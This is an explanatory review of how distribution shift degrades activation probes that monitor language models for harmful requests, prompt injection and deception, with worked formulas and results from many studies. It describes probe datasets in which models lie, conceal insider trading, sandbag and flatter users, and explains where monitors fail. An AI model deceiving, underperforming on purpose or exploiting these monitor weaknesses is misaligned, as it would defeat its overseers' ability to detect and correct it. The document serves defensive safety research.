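# Distribution shift between training and deployment data for activation probes used in AI safety

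## What activation probes are and how deployment data differs from training data

An activation probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations to score some property of the text, such as whether a user wants help with a cyberattack or whether the model is lying. Developers train a probe on labelled examples and then run it on other text, sometimes including everything a deployed model processes. Probes often classify examples like their training data almost perfectly but do much worse on later text. Statisticians call a difference between training data and later data a distribution shift. Researchers agree that distribution shift can badly degrade a probe's performance, but they disagree about why this happens and how much developers can do to fix it.

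### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For every token, each layer computes a vector of numbers called an activation. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, has 28 layers, and each of its activations holds 3,584 numbers. Because the layers mix in information from earlier tokens, the activation at the last token of a request can reflect the whole request. Developers usually pick a single layer near the middle of the stack for a probe. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) used layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B to look for conversations in which the model's output could lead to serious harm.

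The simplest probe is linear. Write x for an activation with d numbers, w for a list of d weights and b for a constant. The probe computes

p = σ(w · x + b), where w · x = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The weighted sum can take any value, and the sigmoid function σ maps it to a number between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 becomes 0.5, and a sum of 2 becomes about 0.88. Geometrically, w is a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far an activation lies along it.

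A text has many tokens and therefore many activations, so the probe also needs a pooling rule that turns them into one score. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, give the standard version, which averages the weighted sums over all n tokens:

p = σ((1/n) Σⱼ w · xⱼ + b).

Other rules use only the last token, the highest score of any token, or the highest average over a sliding window. An attention probe learns from the training data how much weight to give each token. The choice of rule can make little difference on the training set but a large difference in deployment. In a fifty-page document, one incriminating sentence barely changes the average score, while the maximum is more likely to be high by chance than in a short text because it covers many more tokens.

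Training means finding w and b. Each training text i has a label yᵢ, 1 if it has the property and 0 if it lacks it, and an optimiser adjusts the weights to minimise the cross-entropy loss

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)],

which grows without limit as the probe gives the correct label a probability near zero. The language model itself stays fixed throughout. This is ordinary logistic regression, usually with a penalty on large weights. A cruder method needs no optimiser at all: as Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, explain, one can subtract the mean activation of the negative examples from the mean of the positive ones and use the difference as w.

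In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) trained a probe for harmful requests on 450 prompts, using activations from Qwen2.5-7B. The probe has 3,584 weights, and with so many more weights than examples, many directions can separate the training set perfectly. The penalty on large weights selects one of them, but that direction may not separate harmful from harmless prompts outside the training set.

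### Why developers use probes

The main advantage of probes is their low cost. A developer can screen traffic by passing every conversation to a second language model, but Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that a second model as capable as the first could double the cost of the service. A probe reuses activations that the first model has already computed to answer the user, so the only extra work is the weighted sum. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that probes use about a million times less computation than language-model monitors of comparable accuracy. Google DeepMind has deployed probes against misuse in the public versions of Gemini, drawing on the work by Kramár and colleagues on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks.

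A monitor that reads only text can also miss information in the activations, because a model's written reasoning does not always match the computation behind its answer. *Activation Monitoring* (2024) found in experiments that probes and text classifiers make uncorrelated errors, so combining them is attractive even where neither is clearly better.

### Three kinds of shift

The source data is the labelled data on which a developer trains a probe, and the target data is the data on which the probe will run. Each has a joint distribution P(x, y) of activations x and labels y. A distribution shift is any difference between these two distributions. Since P(x, y) equals both P(x)P(y|x) and P(y)P(x|y), the shift can involve a change in any of these factors.

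In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the rule that connects inputs to labels, P(y|x), stays the same. A probe that detects high-stakes conversations might be trained on chat messages and then run on clinical notes. A dangerous drug dose is high-stakes in both, but the activations of clinical notes may lie in a region where the training set had no examples.

Label shift is a change in the proportion of positives, P(y), when the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. McKenzie and colleagues balanced their test sets so that half the conversations were high-stakes. In a public chatbot's traffic, harmful requests may make up one in a thousand or fewer.

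Concept shift occurs when the correct label for the same activations changes, so P(y|x) changes. This can happen with role-play. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as its ordinary assistant self, even when a prompt has told the model to play a flat-earther and the statement fits the role. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) want to detect strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something, and they think it is unclear whether a model playing a role is doing that. If a developer trains a probe on the first definition and deploys it to detect strategic deception, some activations labelled positive in training should now count as negative. Unlabelled traffic can reveal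 a change in the inputs but not a concept shift, because the activations may look exactly as they did before.

Real deployments mix all three, and practitioners tend to describe shifts by their cause instead. The common ones are these:

- Synthetic to real text: McKenzie and colleagues trained on prompts that GPT-4o had written and tested mostly on human text, such as medical dialogues.
- Short to long prompts: Kramár and colleagues left long prompts out of training because they raised its cost more than tenfold.
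- Single to multi-turn: Bajwa and Poesio trained a high-stakes probe on single messages and ran it on whole conversations.
- One kind of lie to another: Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained deception probes on short factual statements and tested them on ten datasets of lies with different motives.
- A new language: Balani and Panda trained on English prompts and tested on nine other languages, from French to Amharic.
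- Text the model did not write: researchers often insert a ready-made response into the model's turn for training, whereas in use the model composes its own.
- An updated model: Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, ran the same prompts through a model before and after fine-tuning or compression, so that texts and labels stayed put while the activations moved.

### Measuring a probe

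Suppose a probe scores nine prompts. The four harmful ones get 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the five harmless ones get 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The base rate, the share of prompts that are harmful, is 4/9, or 44%.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Here, the harmful prompt scores higher in 17 of the 4 × 5 = 20 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.85. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

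AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. To act on a score, a developer has to set a threshold, and the probe flags any prompt that scores at or above it. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags three of the four harmful prompts (a true-positive rate of 75%) and one of the five harmless ones (a false-positive rate of 20%). This pair of rates is the probe's operating point. Shire and Kim (2026) observe in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* that if a shift adds the same amount to every score, AUROC doesn't change, but harmless prompts can cross the threshold.

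If the same probe runs on 100,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful, and only the base rate has changed, its AUROC and its true-positive and false-positive rates stay the same, because they depend only on how scores are distributed within each class. The probe catches 75 harmful prompts but also flags 19,980 harmless ones, so fewer than 4 in every 1,000 flags are correct. Even at a false-positive rate of 1%, there would be about 13 false flags for each correct one. This is why many papers report the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate alongside AUROC. At that rate, the best probe of McKenzie and colleagues caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor they tried. They suggest using probes as a first filter that passes suspicious cases to a monitor that needs more computation, where a false flag uses some extra computation but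 the user doesn't notice it.

Some shifts reduce a probe's performance much more than others. When Balani and Panda used harmless prompts whose wording resembled harmful ones, their English-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.997 in English and 0.993 in French but 0.561 in Amharic, where random guessing would score 0.5. Duan found that reducing the numerical precision of a model's weights lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1 to 3% of cases, while fine-tuning, which trains the model further on new data, did so in 43 to 54%.

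Changing the kind of lie can hurt a probe's performance even more. One probe that Natarajan and colleagues tested scored 0.984 on a dataset in which the model tries to convince a user of something, but 0.374 on one in which it lies about well-known facts under pressure. A score below 0.5 means the probe ranked honest answers above lies more often than the reverse.

One possible cause of such failures is training on lies that the model did not write. Anthropic tested this by collecting lies that open models produced in 12 settings and fine-tuning the same models to detect them. AUROC reached 0.95 on familiar kinds of lies but only about 0.70 to 0.75 on unfamiliar kinds. These detectors were whole fine-tuned models, so the result is only indirect evidence about probes, but it suggests that training on the model's own lies is not enough to prevent these failures.

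### The Apollo deception probe and its datasets

Much of the later work starts from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They wanted a probe to respond to a model's intention to deceive, and they trained it on very simple material.

To build the training data, the researchers take a true statement, such as one about the size of the blue whale, and present it as the model's response to two instructions. One tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other replaces "honest" with "dishonest". The researchers record the activations at each token of the response except the last five, and fit a logistic regression that predicts which instruction preceded the response. Natarajan and colleagues explain that leaving out the last tokens matters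 because the sentence then stops before its ending makes it true or false. The remaining words are identical in both versions, so any difference in the activations must come from the instruction. On a new text, the probe scores every token of the response and averages the scores.

The probe did strikingly well on Llama-3.3-70B given how narrow its training data is. Natarajan and colleagues report AUROCs above 0.96 on tests that included concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance. Shire and Kim cite an AUROC above 0.998 against control responses unrelated to deception, and note that a threshold with a 1% false-positive rate on those controls still missed 4% of the deceptive responses in one dataset. Unrelated negatives are an easier test than honest answers to the same question. For example, Balani and Panda's harmfulness probe had an AUROC of 0.977 in Amharic when the harmless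 prompts came from an unrelated source.

The test datasets have long remained in use. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) describes four of the five and gives label counts, which are based on GPT-4o's judgments and exclude ambiguous responses. The fifth, AI Liar, derives from *How to Catch an AI Liar* by Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), who found that models will lie to pursue a goal, for example when playing a salesperson, without being told to lie.

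| Dataset | What happens | Honest / deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Roleplaying | The model plays a character with a reason to lie, and a user asks a question that touches on it | 59 / 172 |
| Insider Trading Report | Acting as a trader, the model either admits or conceals that it used inside information | 194 / 61 |
| Insider Trading Confirm | After concealing the trade, the model faces a request to confirm that it used no inside information | 38 / 84 |
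| Sandbagging | Instructions tell the model to do badly on some tasks on purpose and to behave normally on others | 375 / 246 |
| AI Liar | Question and answer are the same word for word, and the background facts in the prompt decide whether the answer is a lie | 27 / 27 |

Datasets with the same name can differ between papers. Bajwa and Poesio use 742 Roleplaying examples, with an honest and a deceptive answer for each of 371 scenarios. Natarajan and colleagues' Sandbagging set has 201 examples, while Yoo and Skapars started from 1,000. Smith and colleagues' doubts about role-play also apply here, because most of these scenarios are fictions that invite the model to deceive. A probe that does well on them may be detecting that the model is playing along.

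Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also trained a second probe, on Roleplaying. When Yoo and Skapars trained a probe on that dataset with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, it reached an AUROC of 0.874 on Insider Trading Confirm, 0.706 on Insider Trading Report and 0.606 on Sandbagging. Natarajan and colleagues applied the instruction-pair recipe to Gemma 2 9B and got 0.518 on Sandbagging, barely better than guessing. These results show that a recipe that transferred very well in one set-up can barely transfer in another. They do not refute the original scores, because different models wrote the responses in these studies and the negatives may also differ.

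## The view that probes learn surface cues from their training set

Many researchers think that a probe fails on new data because it learned a surface cue instead of the property it was meant to detect. A surface cue is a feature that accompanies the label in the training data without defining it, such as wording, format or topic. On this view, the probe fails when the cue is missing from the new data or goes with the opposite label.

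The argument is older than language-model probes. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on a standard benchmark but fails in harder conditions, such as real use. A classifier that has seen cows only on grass and camels only on sand may call a cow on a beach a camel. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, apply this example to truth probes and think truth is the harder case, because developers can label only statements whose truth they already know. On those statements, truth coincides with many other properties, such as being both true and commonly believed, or both true and free of negation. A probe that picks up one of these properties will score as well on held-out statements from the same source as a probe that tracks truth.

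In the current version of the argument, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) say in *The Geometry of Lies* that many directions fit a small training set, and that a probe can learn any feature that works well enough on that set. They list cues that other researchers have found probes use, including negation, writing style, the probability of a text and the presence of a deception-related scenario.

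### A two-feature example

Suppose the label y is +1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones, and a probe has two features to work with. One follows the concept of harmfulness, and the other follows a cue, such as phrasing the prompt as a blunt "how to" question:

concept: x₁ = y + ε₁, cue: x₂ = y + ε₂.

The noise terms ε₁ and ε₂ are independent and normal, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5, so the cue is less noisy than the concept. For such noise, the best weight for each feature is proportional to the gap between its class means divided by its noise variance. That gives 2/1 = 2 for the concept and 2/0.25 = 8 for the cue. Only the ratio of the weights affects the ranking, so weights of 1 and 4 work equally well and give the score s = x₁ + 4x₂.

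On source data, the score averages +5 for harmful prompts and −5 for harmless ones, with a variance of 1 + 16 × 0.25 = 5 in each class. When two normal distributions have the same variance v and means a distance D apart, the AUROC is Φ(D/√(2v)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Here it is Φ(10/√10), or 0.999. If the cue behaves differently in the target data, only the means change:

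| Cue in the target data | Mean score, harmful / harmless | AUROC, weights 1 and 4 | AUROC, concept only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the label, as in training | +5 / −5 | 0.999 | 0.92 |
| Carries no information | +1 / −1 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Reverses | −3 / +3 | 0.03 | 0.92 |

The weights of 1 on the concept and 4 on the cue are the best possible for the source data, and a larger sample from the same source would only make the estimates of them more precise. A developer who compared the two probes on held-out source data would choose the one that later fails, because it scores 0.999 and the other scores 0.92. The failing probe does use the concept, but its weight on the cue is so large that when the cue is pure noise, the noise obscures much of the concept's signal.

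### Many directions fit the same training set

The example assumes enough data to find the best weights, which probe developers rarely have. Balani and Panda's probe has 3,584 weights but only 450 training prompts. Adding a vector at right angles to all the training activations to its weights changes no training score, and there are at least 3,134 independent vectors of this kind. The training labels therefore don't constrain the weights in most directions.

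The penalty on large weights sets those unconstrained components to zero, but it also favours features that move the activations a long way, because they can separate the classes with smaller weights. If topic shifts the activations four times as far as harmfulness does, and both separate the training set perfectly, the separating direction with the smallest weights puts four times as much weight on topic as on harmfulness.

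In one experiment on an image classifier, features that tend to appear alongside an object were nearly as useful for training a probe to find it as images of the object itself. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 kinds of object, each on 50 images with the object and 50 without, and every training set was perfectly separable. For each object, they then collected images without the object that the probe had flagged by mistake, and trained a second probe with those images as its positives. Although the second probe had no examples of the object, it classified new images correctly 74% of the time on average, compared with 81% for the first probe and 50% for guessing. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.62, but this is weaker evidence than the accuracy, because part of the similarity comes from choosing images that score high along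 the first direction.

A probe might be able to extract almost anything from a large enough set of features. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) prove a version of this for random features. In their simulation, a linear readout recovered two hidden variables almost perfectly from an untrained network about 100 units wide. But the worry seems exaggerated for probes that detect truth in language models. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights and trained probes on its activations for true and false statements about animals. The AUROC on held-out statements was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the real weights. The probes were therefore reading something the model had learned in pretraining, though it could still be a property that merely coincides with truth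 in simple sentences.

### The negation failure

The first well-known case of a reversing cue came from truth probes. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probe, a small neural network rather than a linear classifier, using activations from LLaMA 30B. They trained it on statements about several topics and tested it on a held-out topic. It was 81 to 83% accurate on scientific facts and 72 to 77% on companies. When they negated the test statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37 to 41% on facts and 43 to 56% on companies, compared with about 50% for guessing.

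Levinstein and Herrmann added the affirmative versions of the test statements to the training set, along with negated statements from the other topic, but accuracy rose only to between 53 and 63%. They also tried Contrast-Consistent Search, which needs no truth labels and trains a probe to give a statement and its negation confident scores that add up to one. A probe can meet both requirements by detecting the word "not", and the probes mostly did this. At the last layer, the average score was 0.97 for affirmative statements and 0.04 for negated ones, while accuracy was 55%.

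Bürger and colleagues (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, later gave a geometric explanation. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. In their account, the part of an activation that depends on truth is

t·g + t·p·q,

where g is a general truth direction and q is a direction whose sign flips under negation. True and false affirmative statements separate along g + q, and negated ones along g − q. A probe that takes g + q as its weights will separate negated statements by an amount proportional to

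(g + q) · (g − q) = |g|² − |q|².

It transfers when g is longer than q, does no better than chance when they are equally long, and inverts when q is longer.

The relative strength of the general truth direction and the one that flips under negation depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 the probes were almost perfect on statements of the same kind, but in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0. They transferred well in the middle layers. At layer 7, the direction that flips under negation explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general one about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues studied, each explained about 33%, and in later layers the general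 direction explained more than the other. Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the two-direction picture as a description of one stage of the model's processing.

The choice of layer cannot explain the original failure, though, because Levinstein and Herrmann used layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model. Bao and colleagues attribute it to the model instead. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes beat chance on none of the topics with Llama-2-7B and on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Beating chance is a weak test, since an AUROC of 0.51 would pass, but results improved fairly steadily across models of increasing ability. Other tests on Llama 2 models were more encouraging. *How well do truth probes generalise?* (mishajw, 2024) found that 36% of probes from the middle and later layers kept over 80% of the attainable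 accuracy on unfamiliar datasets.

Later work confirmed that a truth probe can learn a feature that reverses under negation. It also showed that probes trained on the same data can fail at one layer and work a few layers later, so the training set alone does not determine whether a probe learns that feature.

### Harmful prompts and "how to make a bread"

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct case for the surface-cue view. It studand tested probes for harmful prompts in seven instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with between 4 and 72 billion parameters. The probe was a support vector machine, a classifier that finds the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. Its input was the activation of the prompt's last token at the last layer.

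They drew harmful prompts from seven public collections and harmless ones from four, taking at most 500 from each. Probes trained on one harmful and one harmless collection always scored above 98% accuracy on held-out prompts from the same pair. To test probes on collections they hadn't been trained on, they took harmless training prompts from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. They then tested the probes on Dolly, which also contains everyday instructions, and on HarmBench and AdvBench, which contain harmful requests. The ranges below cover all seven models.

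| Harmful training prompts | Same sources | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100% | 79.2–87.6% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4% | 89.0–95.2% | 0.0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% |

The probe on Gemma-3-27b scored 99.4% on data like its training set but missed every HarmBench prompt. Probes on larger models did no better than probes on smaller ones.

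To find the features behind these results, Wang and colleagues first trained naive Bayes classifiers on the same pairs of collections. These classifiers only count how often words and short phrases occur in each class. Without access to a language model, they reached accuracies between 84 and 100%, mostly above 95%.

Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o "clean" the harmful prompts by swapping dangerous words for harmless ones while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They trained probes to distinguish harmless prompts from Alpaca or Dolly from the prompts in one of four harmful collections. The probes classified at least 98.6% of the original harmful prompts correctly but only 8 to 37% of the cleaned ones, and flagged the rest as harmful. When GPT-4o reworded the cleaned prompts from two of the collections without changing their meaning,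 the probes classified 83 to 100% of them as harmless. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned the phrasing typical of harmful datasets.

Single words also affected the probes' output. The probes flagged 40 to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which includes harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

Changing the layer or the model's training made little difference. Even activations from the first layer, where the model has barely processed the prompt, gave 94 to 98% accuracy on familiar data, so something very shallow must separate these datasets. Probes on base models, which have had no instruction tuning, failed in the same way as probes on tuned models. Yet when three of the models were asked directly whether a prompt was harmful, they answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time, so they can evidently make the distinction, although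 this does not show that they make it without being asked.

### What the harmful-prompt experiments establish

The results on the cleaned prompts are hard to explain without surface cues, because a probe that responded only to harmful intent would not flag instructions for baking bread. Some of the other evidence is weaker than it looks.

The near-zero accuracies come from test sets that contain only one class, with a threshold fixed in training. Accuracy on such a test set cannot distinguish a probe that no longer ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones from a probe whose scores have all moved down. In the two-feature example, suppose every target prompt, harmful or not, is phrased like a harmless training prompt, so that the cue averages −1. Harmful prompts then score −3 on average and harmless ones −5. With the threshold at 0, the probe catches only 9% of the harmful prompts, although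 its AUROC is still 0.74.

The published figures allow a partial check of whether the probes' ranking of prompts also got worse, since HarmBench gives a true-positive rate and Dolly gives a false-positive rate at the same threshold. In nine of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged harmless Dolly prompts more often than HarmBench prompts. A good ranking would not produce that result at any threshold, so the ranking had probably worsened too, though it is unclear by how much. The Gemma-3-27b probe that scored 0% on HarmBench flagged 10.2% of Dolly prompts, which shows only that its AUROC for separating the two sets was at most 0.90.

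A test in *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) avoids this problem. It ranks each dataset's harmful prompts against one shared pool of harmless prompts, using a probe trained on no examples from that dataset. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC for HarmBench was about 0.81. Wang and colleagues had reported accuracies of 7.5% and 29% on HarmBench with the instruction-tuned version of that model. The two studies differ in more than the measure, since David and Fomin also trained on many more datasets, but an AUROC of 0.81 is poor rather than catastrophic.

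All the harmless examples in the unseen-data test came from Alpaca, which differs from a list of forbidden questions in topic, tone and format as well as harmfulness. Wang and colleagues also tried logistic regression and a small neural network, found the same failure on cleaned prompts, and concluded that superficial learning is "inherent to the probing paradigm". But all three classifiers were trained on the same kind of data, so the experiment cannot show whether the failure comes from probing itself or from that data.

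The naive Bayes comparison has a similar limit. It shows that a classifier can score well on data like its training set by counting words, so a high score on such data is almost no evidence of understanding. It does not show that the probe also counts words, because two classifiers can agree on easy examples for different reasons. *Activation Monitoring* reports that probes and text classifiers make uncorrelated errors, which suggests that they often rely on different features.

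Wang and colleagues showed that harmless requests stop triggering the probe once GPT-4o rephrases them, but they did not rephrase the harmful originals in the same way. If the probe still flagged those, it would be using both phrasing and content, whereas if it missed them, it would be relying on phrasing alone. The rephrased requests may also retain traces of the originals, since Wang and colleagues told GPT-4o to choose replacements that sound or look like the dangerous words.

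### Removing a cue from the training data

A better test of the view is to remove a suspected cue from the training data and change nothing else. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) did this for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent reads while working for a user. Developers usually train prompt-injection probes on recordings of attacked agents. The positives are the moments just after the agent reads the injected text, and the negatives are other moments from the same recordings. Injections therefore tend to come at predictable points and to make the text longer. A classifier that used only seven measures of position and length, and nothing from the model, reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 on the standard test.

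Kale and Vishwanath compared each attack with two harmless counterparts: the same moment in the same task without the injection (a "twin"), and a harmless notice in the attack's formatting (a "look-alike"). Across six open models, probes trained by the standard recipe flagged a median of 80% of the twins and 98% of the look-alikes. They still ranked attacks above twins with an AUROC of 0.87, so they had learned something about the injection itself. The researchers then kept one classifier and one layer for each model and changed only the training data. These are the median shares of harmless cases that the probes flagged:

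| Training data | Twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57% | 96% |
| Standard plus twins | 22% | 89% |
| Standard plus look-alikes | 37% | 12% |
| Standard plus both | 16% | 9% |

Adding twins to the training data mainly removed errors due to position, and adding look-alikes removed errors due to formatting. This is the strongest evidence for the surface-cue view, because it links specific errors to specific gaps in the training data. It also counts against the claim that superficial learning is inherent to probes. Probes trained with all the additions, including attacks written as plain text, flagged 17% of twins and 11% of look-alikes.

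The benefit was narrower in applications that the probes had not seen, where removing the cues reduced false alarms without making the probes much better at recognising attacks. The same additions cut false alarms on twins from 39% to 6%, but the AUROC for distinguishing attacks from twins rose only from 0.91 to 0.92. The share of plain-text attacks that the probes flagged at the default threshold fell from 89% to 58%.

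Evidence about deception probes is more ambiguous. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) describes a test in which the Apollo probes often flagged false statements made with no intent to deceive, including sarcasm, "wrong answers only" games and actors rehearsing a deceptive line. But the probes' training data included an instruction to pretend to be dishonest, which resembles a "wrong answers only" game, so some of these false alarms may reflect what the training labels meant rather than an accidental cue.

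Surface cues can also make transfer look better than it is. Al Zami and colleagues examined a dataset in which models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions. For Llama-3.3-70B, 125 of the 139 lies were denials of knowledge, so a rule that flags every such denial reaches an AUROC of 0.916. Some directions the researchers had built from role-played honest and deceptive characters also separated the lies from honest replies well. But among replies with the identical sentence "I do not know the answer", those directions did no better at the model's middle layer than random ones could. A probe that had learned the same cue from its training data would appear to have generalised to this dataset.

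The main challenge to the view is that such cues may not explain most of the loss. According to David and Fomin, Fomin (2026) found that classifiers for malicious prompts scored 8 to 16 AUROC points lower (on a 100-point scale) when the test dataset was absent from training. Fomin then looked for dataset-specific shortcuts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Fomin found such shortcuts, but they did not causally account for the loss. The method can only test cues that the autoencoder isolates, so it could miss a cue spread thinly over many features. Even so, finding that a probe uses a cue does not show that the cue causes most of the probe's losses on new data.

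## The view that a general signal exists and training misses it

A probe can fail on new data even when the model's activations contain a direction that would work on both the old data and the new. Some researchers think this happens often. They argue that many directions fit the source data, so poor transfer shows only that training found the wrong one, and a general direction may still exist. This view is compatible with the idea that probes learn surface cues, since a cue can pull training towards a narrow direction. But it also holds that a developer could get good transfer from the same activations with a better way of choosing directions.

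This view requires the target activations to separate positives from negatives, and a single direction to do so in both the source and the target data. Researchers check the first condition by training a reference probe on labelled target data. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) compared such probes with transferred ones. After each response from Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, they asked the model whether the response was deceptive, filled in "No" as its answer and recorded the activation at the last token. A probe trained on these activations from a separate set of lies and honest answers had an average AUROC of 0.41 on four new datasets. Probes trained on half of each new dataset and tested on the other half averaged 0.93.

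The activations separated the lies from the honest answers, but perhaps through features unrelated to lying, since a target-trained probe can learn the surface cues of the target dataset. In one of the four datasets, models falsely deny knowing how to carry out hazardous tasks, and the target-trained probes scored about 0.95. Al Zami and colleagues showed that on data of this kind, a rule that flags every denial of knowledge can do almost as well. The score of a target-trained probe is best read as an upper limit on what transfer could achieve. The second condition, that one direction works on both the training and target data, needs separate evidence.

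### Five types of truth and two unusual kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, make the most detailed case for the view. They try to reconcile two lines of research. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) reported that probes trained on more than 40 datasets reached about 70% accuracy on types of task absent from their training data, and presented this as evidence that models have one general direction for truth. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reported that probes trained on different tasks point in almost perpendicular directions, and concluded that each task has its own truth direction. Ying and colleagues think both kinds of direction exist in the same activations, along with many that are partly general.

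The study's main datasets contain true and false statements of five types: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and ethical judgments. It also includes two unusual kinds of lie.

For sycophantic lies, they first asked the model multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics to find out what it would answer by itself. They then asked again with a short biography of an expert user who preferred a particular answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the response as a lie. Each lie is paired with an honest response to the same question and biography, except that the user prefers the model's original answer.

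For expectation-inverted lies, Ying and colleagues told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. Because the user now expects falsehoods, they labelled the true statements as lies and the false ones as honest, which reverses the usual labels. A probe that detected literal truth perfectly would have an AUROC of 0 on this dataset.

They trained logistic regressions on activations from layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B, averaged over the response. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on new examples from its own domain. Probes for the five types of truth also transferred well to one another. The one trained on definitions, for example, scored 0.99 on empirical facts. But these five probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies, and the probe trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements. Yet a single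 probe trained on all the domains did about as well on each of them as the best single-domain probe.

Bürger and colleagues' account of negation suggests how training on ordinary statements could miss a direction that works everywhere. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let e be +1 under an ordinary prompt and −1 under the prompt that asks for dishonesty. By the labels above, a statement is honest when t·e = +1. Suppose the part of an activation that depends on truth is

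t·g + t·e·h,

where g is a direction for literal truth and h is a direction for doing what the user expects. In ordinary statements e is always +1, so the training data contain only the sum g + h, and a probe has no way to tell the two apart. If it takes g + h as its weights, it separates honest from dishonest statements in the inverted data by an amount proportional to

(g + h) · (h − g) = |h|² − |g|².

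This is close to zero when g and h are about equally long, so the AUROC would be near 0.5. A probe trained on both datasets can use h alone, since h has the right sign in both. The general direction h was also available in the ordinary data, but nothing in that data favoured it over g.

All the statements in the five truth datasets are fairly easy to judge. Poulis and colleagues varied the difficulty, using sums of up to three operations and statements about how many cities on a list are in a given country. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes could read the truth of simple facts from early layers, but the truth of sums and longer counts only from much later ones. Probes also transferred worse as the number of steps increased. If a model has not yet computed an answer by the layer that a probe reads, no direction at that layer will help. Poulis and colleagues also found that telling the model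 to judge whether a statement was correct changed the truth directions and could improve transfer between simple factual tasks. Whether a general direction exists therefore depends partly on the layer and on the instructions in the prompt.

### Comparing two probes on the target data

Researchers usually compare two probes by the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors. Most of the probes that Ying and colleagues trained look unrelated on this measure, with cosines near zero even for pairs that transfer almost perfectly. They attribute this to the plain cosine counting every dimension equally. Each activation in their model has 8,192 dimensions, but the activations in their data vary mostly along fewer than 100 directions. Two probes can have completely different weights along the remaining directions and still give every text nearly the same score.

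They use the Mahalanobis cosine instead. If a and b are the weight vectors of the source-trained and target-trained probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the target activations, then

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb).

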